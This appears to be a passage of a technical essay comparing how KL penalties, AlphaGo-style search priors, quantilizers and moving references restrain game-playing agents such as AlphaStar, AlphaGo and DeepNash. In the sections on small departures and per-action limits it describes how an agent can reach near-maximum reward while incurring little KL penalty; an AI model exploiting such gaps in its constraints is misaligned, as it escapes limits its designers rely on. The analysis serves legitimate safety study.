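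Even a small divergence would need careful interpretation. Suppose the final agent differed from the supervised policy by an average of only 0.005 nats per action, which would be hard to notice in any single decision. Over a game, the expected divergences add up, so 2,000 actions would give

$$2{,}000 \times 0.005 = 10 \text{ nats}$$

Someone who knew both policies exactly could then usually tell from one complete game which had played it, with typical odds of about e^10, or 22,000 to 1. An agent can therefore be close to human play in each decision and still play a ten-minute game that is recognisably different from a human's.

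How human-like AlphaStar's play looks also depends on which humans it is compared with. The final agents were far stronger than the supervised policy, so some of the differences between them should also be found between stronger and weaker human players. A fair test would compare the final agents with Grandmasters. DeepMind released AlphaStar's ladder replays, pseudocode and details of the network's design, but the paper's statement on code and data lists no trained weights, so outsiders can't run AlphaStar on human games. They could instead train a network to predict Grandmasters' actions from the public human replays, then measure how much worse it predicts AlphaStar's.

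## Do a search prior and a KL penalty restrain an agent in the same way?

AlphaGo's search prior and AlphaStar's KL penalty both pull a program towards what human players would do, and both let it depart from human play when the gain is large enough. They are mathematically more similar than they look, because a search guided by a prior behaves roughly as if it were subject to a KL penalty. But the prior's pull weakens as the search goes on, and the two methods can differ greatly in how they treat moves that people almost never play.

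### The policy that a KL penalty favours

Take a single situation in which each action *a* has a known value Q(a) and a reference policy gives it probability π_ref(a). An agent with a KL penalty chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. The gain from adding probability must therefore be the same for every action. That gain is the derivative with respect to π(a), which is Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − λ. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

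$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

Each action's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. When λ is large, the factors are nearly equal and the agent closely follows the reference, while a small λ makes it mostly pick the most valuable action. An action that the reference never takes has zero probability for any λ.

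Suppose three moves have reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.70. People almost never play the third move, but it looks much better than the others. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.60e^5 ≈ 89.0, 0.39e^5.2 ≈ 70.7 and 0.01e^7 ≈ 11.0. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.52, 0.41 and 0.06.

The rare move is now six times as likely as before, but the agent still passes it up 94% of the time. The agent's average value is 0.52, compared with 0.70 if it always played the rare move. If the 0.70 estimate is right, the penalty makes the agent miss a strong move most of the time, but if the estimate comes from an error or from a reward that omits something important, the penalty has mostly prevented a mistake.

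In a game with many steps, the same formula applies at every step if Q also includes future rewards and penalties. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives this version and shows that any other policy falls short of the best penalised score by λ times its expected KL divergence from the best policy, summed over the steps.

### What does AlphaZero's search optimise?

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's search approximately solves a similar problem with the two policies in the KL divergence swapped. They start from the share of visits that each move has received,

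$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1 + N(a)}{|A| + N}$$

where N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the total and |A| is the number of legal moves. The extra visit per move only avoids division by zero. With this definition, the PUCT score becomes

$$Q(a) + \lambda_N\,\frac{P(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where P is the search prior and *c* is the exploration constant.

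Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score. The visit increases that move's share, which lowers its score and slightly raises the others, so the search keeps levelling the scores. If it could level them completely, every score would equal the same number α, and the visit shares would be

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with α chosen so that they add up to 1. This is exactly the policy that maximises average value minus λ_N·KL(P‖π).

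In the three-move example with λ = 0.1, α comes to about 0.702. The search would give the moves 0.30, 0.21 and 0.49 of its visits, so the rare move gets about half of them. Other values of λ give:

| λ | Policy under a penalty of λ·KL(π‖π_ref) | Policy that search approximates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.59, 0.39, 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.52, 0.41, 0.06 | 0.30, 0.21, 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.003, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.06, 0.04, 0.90 |

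KL(P‖π) mainly penalises taking probability away from the common moves. The search form therefore adopts the rare move sooner, at λ = 0.1, but keeps more probability on the common moves at λ = 0.02.

The gap is larger for even rarer moves. If the third move's prior falls to 0.0001 and the second's rises to 0.3999, the third move's probability is about 0.07% under the KL(π‖π_ref) penalty at λ = 0.1, but still 48% under the search formula. A real search has to try a move before it can find out that the move is strong, so a very low prior mostly delays a strong move.

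DeepMind's paper doesn't make clear which policy comes first in AlphaStar's KL penalty, so we can't say that a swapped order separates AlphaStar from AlphaGo. If the supervised policy comes first, the ideal policy in a single situation has the same form as the search's, and the remaining difference is how λ behaves.

### How quickly does the prior weaken?

Once a position has had more visits than it has legal moves, λ_N falls, eventually in proportion to 1/√N. With AlphaGo's exploration constant of 5 and 250 legal moves, nearly all of them with negligible priors, the example works out as follows:

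| Simulations | λ_N | Rare move's share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 49% |
| 20,000 | 0.035 | 82% |
| 62,500 | 0.020 | 90% |
| 200,000 | 0.011 | 94% |

A KL penalty's coefficient stays where the designer sets it, so longer training brings the agent closer to the same compromise between reward and similarity to human play, but not beyond it. Faynt's small network, which stalled under a tight penalty, may be an example.

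A search can reasonably rely less on its prior as simulations accumulate, because more simulations usually also improve its value estimates. A move's average value after 60,000 simulations rests on far more evidence than its average after 60, so the human's first guess matters less. Longer training does not fix a flawed reward in the same way. If the reward omits something that matters, it still omits it after a billion steps, so a designer may want the KL penalty to hold throughout training.

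The prior's influence also weakens separately at each position in the tree. Positions many moves ahead receive few visits, so the prior still largely determines which moves are searched there, even when it has lost most of its influence over the move about to be played.

The argument so far treats the search as if it solved the problem exactly. Grill and colleagues show that if the target policy stayed fixed, no move's visit share would differ from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). For 250 legal moves, that is 13 percentage points after 1,600 simulations and 0.4 after 62,500. They also built a version of MuZero that computes the exact solution and uses it to act, search and learn. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, this version clearly beat the original with 5 simulations per step, but the two performed about equally well with 24 or more. We would expect this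 if visit counts are a coarse approximation that improves with more search.

### Is AlphaGo a utility maximiser?

AlphaGo chooses moves by looking ahead for the ones most likely to win, so it can seem odd that a network trained only to imitate human players made it so much stronger.

In the formula above, λ_N goes to zero with unlimited simulations, so only the values matter. This agrees with the AlphaGo paper's remark that the selection rule "asymptotically prefers actions with high action value". With a finite number of simulations, the program behaves as if it were maximising value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. AlphaGo is still a value maximiser, but its computing time is limited and it uses imitation to decide where to search.

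The ratings don't strongly support another explanation, that the policy network keeps AlphaGo's search away from positions that its value network overrates. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating more when only rollouts evaluated positions than when only the value network did, so the policy network mattered more in the version with no value network errors to correct. But rollouts also produce errors, and the policy network may have been compensating for those.

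Could AlphaGo have replaced the policy network with brute force, say by searching 40 times as much? Silver and colleagues measured how the full program's strength grew with hardware, at two seconds per move:

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| 2 | 48 | 8 | 2,393 |
| 16 | 48 | 8 | 2,778 |
| 32 | 48 | 8 | 2,867 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

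Going from one thread to 40 gained 687 points, and then multiplying the CPUs by 40 and the GPUs by 35 gained only 278 more. The policy network was worth 813 points in the other tournament, so 40 times the search probably wouldn't have made up for losing it. The table tests this only indirectly, because every program in it had the policy network, and a weaker program might have gained more from extra hardware.

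The ratings also compare the policy network with a weaker prior, the tree policy, rather than with a search that has no prior. A good prior need not rank moves by strength. A sacrifice that fails nine times in ten may still deserve a few simulations because it wins the game the other time. AlphaGo's supervised policy learned to predict human moves, which only approximates which moves are worth searching. AlphaGo Zero's prior was trained on the search's visit counts, which are closer to that target.

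### Small departures over a long game

Per-step KL divergences add up over a game, so an agent that diverges from its reference policy by 0.01 nats at each of 5,000 steps diverges by 50 nats over the whole game.

Very different agents can have nearly the same total KL divergence from the reference. One might shift every decision slightly. Another might copy the reference exactly except at five decisions, where it always takes an action that the reference takes one time in 10,000. Each of those five decisions adds ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, for a total of about 46. The average divergence per step would be nearly the same for both agents, though a person watching would probably notice only the second agent's deviations.

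The coefficient λ limits the total divergence from the reference if the penalty counts towards the score that the agent maximises. An agent can always copy the reference, which incurs no penalty and scores at worst −1, and no policy can score more than +1 from winning. The best policy therefore diverges from the reference by at most 2/λ nats in a game. That limit is 50 nats for λ = 0.04 and 1 nat for λ = 2. AlphaStar's penalty was a separate loss, so this bound doesn't apply to it directly.

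The reference policy may also be an inaccurate model of human play. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. A supervised policy trained on a finite number of games might still give a probability of 0.1% to an action that human players never take. If the agent matches the supervised policy exactly, KL(agent‖supervised) is zero while KL(agent‖human) is infinite.

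"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that a KL penalty can fail to restrain an agent when the reference policy is an idealised Bayesian imitator of humans. After an event unlike anything in its data, the imitator still gives some probability to simple behaviour that the humans would never show, so an agent can get close to the maximum reward while incurring only a small KL penalty. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, and the paper says that today's systems are too weak to show this failure exactly, but it reports signs of the same problem in a fine-tuned language model. For a StarCraft agent, this suggests that the penalty is the weakest guide to human behaviour in situations unlike those in the replays.

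Cohen and colleagues still rate KL above the alternatives. Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, would penalize an agent by only 0.01 for a 1% chance of doing something its reference never does, whereas KL(agent‖reference) would be infinite.

### A limit on each action

Neither the prior nor the penalty sets a fixed limit on how much likelier a single action can become. Under a KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, an action's probability can rise to at most e^(d/λ) times its reference probability, where *d* is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. In the example *d* is 0.2, so the limit is about 7 at λ = 0.1 and 22,000 at λ = 0.02. If the values spanned AlphaGo's full scale from −1 to +1, the limit would be about 485 million even at λ = 0.1. The limit therefore depends on estimates that a cautious designer may not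 trust. Under the search formula, a strong enough move can take nearly all the visits however low its prior.

A quantilizer sets the limit directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked. Her concern was an agent whose utility function leaves out things that its operators care about, such as a trading program that makes money without regard for whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer with fraction *q* works in three steps:

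1. Rank the actions by estimated value.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their reference probabilities add up to *q*, splitting the last one if necessary.
3. Choose among the kept actions in proportion to the reference probability that remains.

Because the last step divides by *q*, an action becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was. In the three-move example with *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps all of the rare move's 0.01 and 0.09 of the second move's 0.39. Dividing by 0.1 then gives the rare move a probability of 0.10, the second move 0.90 and the first move 0.

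Now let the rare move have a hidden cost of 100 that the values don't include:

| Policy | Chance of the rare move | Expected hidden cost | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1 | 0.51 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6% | 6 | 0.52 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 10 | 0.54 |
| Search formula, λ = 0.1 | 49% | 49 | 0.60 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, λ = 0.02 | 99% | 99 | 0.70 |

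The tighter KL penalty does better than the quantilizer here, but only because the values are close together. If the rare move's estimated value rose to 1.5, the same penalty would play it more than 99% of the time, while the quantilizer would still play it 10% of the time. *explained simply quantilizers*, a forum explanation, states the central theorem in plain words. If all you know about the true cost is that the reference policy's expected cost is bounded, you can't do better than quantilization. It also describes an easy approximation, drawing N actions from the reference and taking the best. With N = 10, this would play the rare move 9.6% of the time.

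A limit on KL divergence doesn't provide the same protection. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is never more than ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats from its reference. But a policy that takes an action 20% of the time when the reference takes it one time in a million, and otherwise copies the reference, is only 2.26 nats away, even though it makes that action 200,000 times more likely.

The quantilizer's guarantee also weakens over many steps. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.5, a sequence of ten decisions can become 2^10 = 1,024 times more likely than under its reference. To keep the original limit, the agent has to quantilize over plans for the whole game, and it can then win at most 1/q times as often as its reference. AlphaStar could become as strong as it did only because it had no such limit. Its supervised policies would beat its final agents in fewer than one game in 10,000,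 so a quantilizer based on those policies with q = 0.01 would beat the same agents in fewer than one in 100.

### Where does the humanlikeness come from?

These formulas pull the agent towards whatever policy serves as the reference, which need not come from human play. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the reference is the program's own network, which has learned from its earlier searches.

A reference that follows the agent also restrains it much less. In the three-move example, keep λ at 0.1 and the values unchanged, but replace the reference with the new policy after each round:

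| Rounds | Rare move's probability, KL(π‖π_ref) penalty | Rare move's probability, search formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 6% | 49% |
| 2 | 32% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% |

With a fixed reference, both would stay at their first-round figures. For the KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, five rounds with a moving reference at λ = 0.1 give exactly the same policy as a fixed reference at λ = 0.02. A moving reference therefore limits how fast the agent changes, but not how much it can eventually change.

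DeepMind deliberately used a moving reference in DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained DeepNash entirely by self-play, without human games or search. They acknowledge that expert data and similar aids had stabilised learning in earlier complex games, but object that such methods lack theoretical foundations and are hard to tune and to transfer to new games.

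DeepNash subtracts η ln(π(a)/π_reg(a)) from a player's reward for each action and adds the opponent's corresponding term, which keeps the game zero-sum. Averaged over the player's actions, the subtracted term is η·KL(π‖π_reg). Once the policy approximately settles, it becomes the next π_reg. In the idealised version of the algorithm, the sequence of policies provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

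The team illustrates this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first reference plays heads 99.9% of the time and η is 0.2. After one round the matching player plays heads 89.6% of the time and the opponent 26.3%. The formula for a KL penalty confirms the matching player's figure. Against that opponent, at stakes of one point, heads is worth 0.263 − 0.737 = −0.474 and tails is worth +0.474. The weights are 0.999e^(−2.37) ≈ 0.0934 and 0.001e^(2.37) ≈ 0.0107, which give heads a probability of about 90%. Further rounds move both players towards the 50–50 equilibrium, where the original preference for heads is gone.

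DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon platform in April 2022 and placed third in the platform's all-time ranking. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), a later program, Ataraxos, beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin, using self-play and search during the game. A KL penalty can therefore help a program learn expert-level play without making it imitate anyone.

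Search can also stay close to human play if the reference is human and doesn't move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took networks trained on human games, added a search of 50 simulations per move, and varied the exploration constant *c*. They then measured how often the program's top choice was the human's move:

| Network and players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
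|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, chess players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1900, chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

With a suitable constant c, search made each network slightly better at predicting human moves. With some settings, adding search also let a network win more than 90% of games against the same network without it. At c = 0.5, where the prior has the least influence, all three networks predicted human moves less well than they did without search. This may help explain why Maia matched human moves less often when its developers added a small search, though the tests also differed in other ways.

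The stronger players' results peak at a lower constant *c*, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to deeper planning and more attention to small differences in value. The best *c* also depends on the length of the search. λ_N shrinks with more simulations, so a longer search needs a larger *c* to stay equally close to its reference.

The same team applied a penalty of λ·KL(π‖human) to search in the version of Diplomacy without negotiation, a game of shifting alliances in which all players move at once. Earlier search methods predicted expert players' moves poorly. The penalised search predicted them as accurately as pure imitation did, and played much better. Human conventions matter more here than in chess because a player often does well by doing what the others expect. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow local drivers' convention even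 if self-play would have settled on a different one that works equally well.
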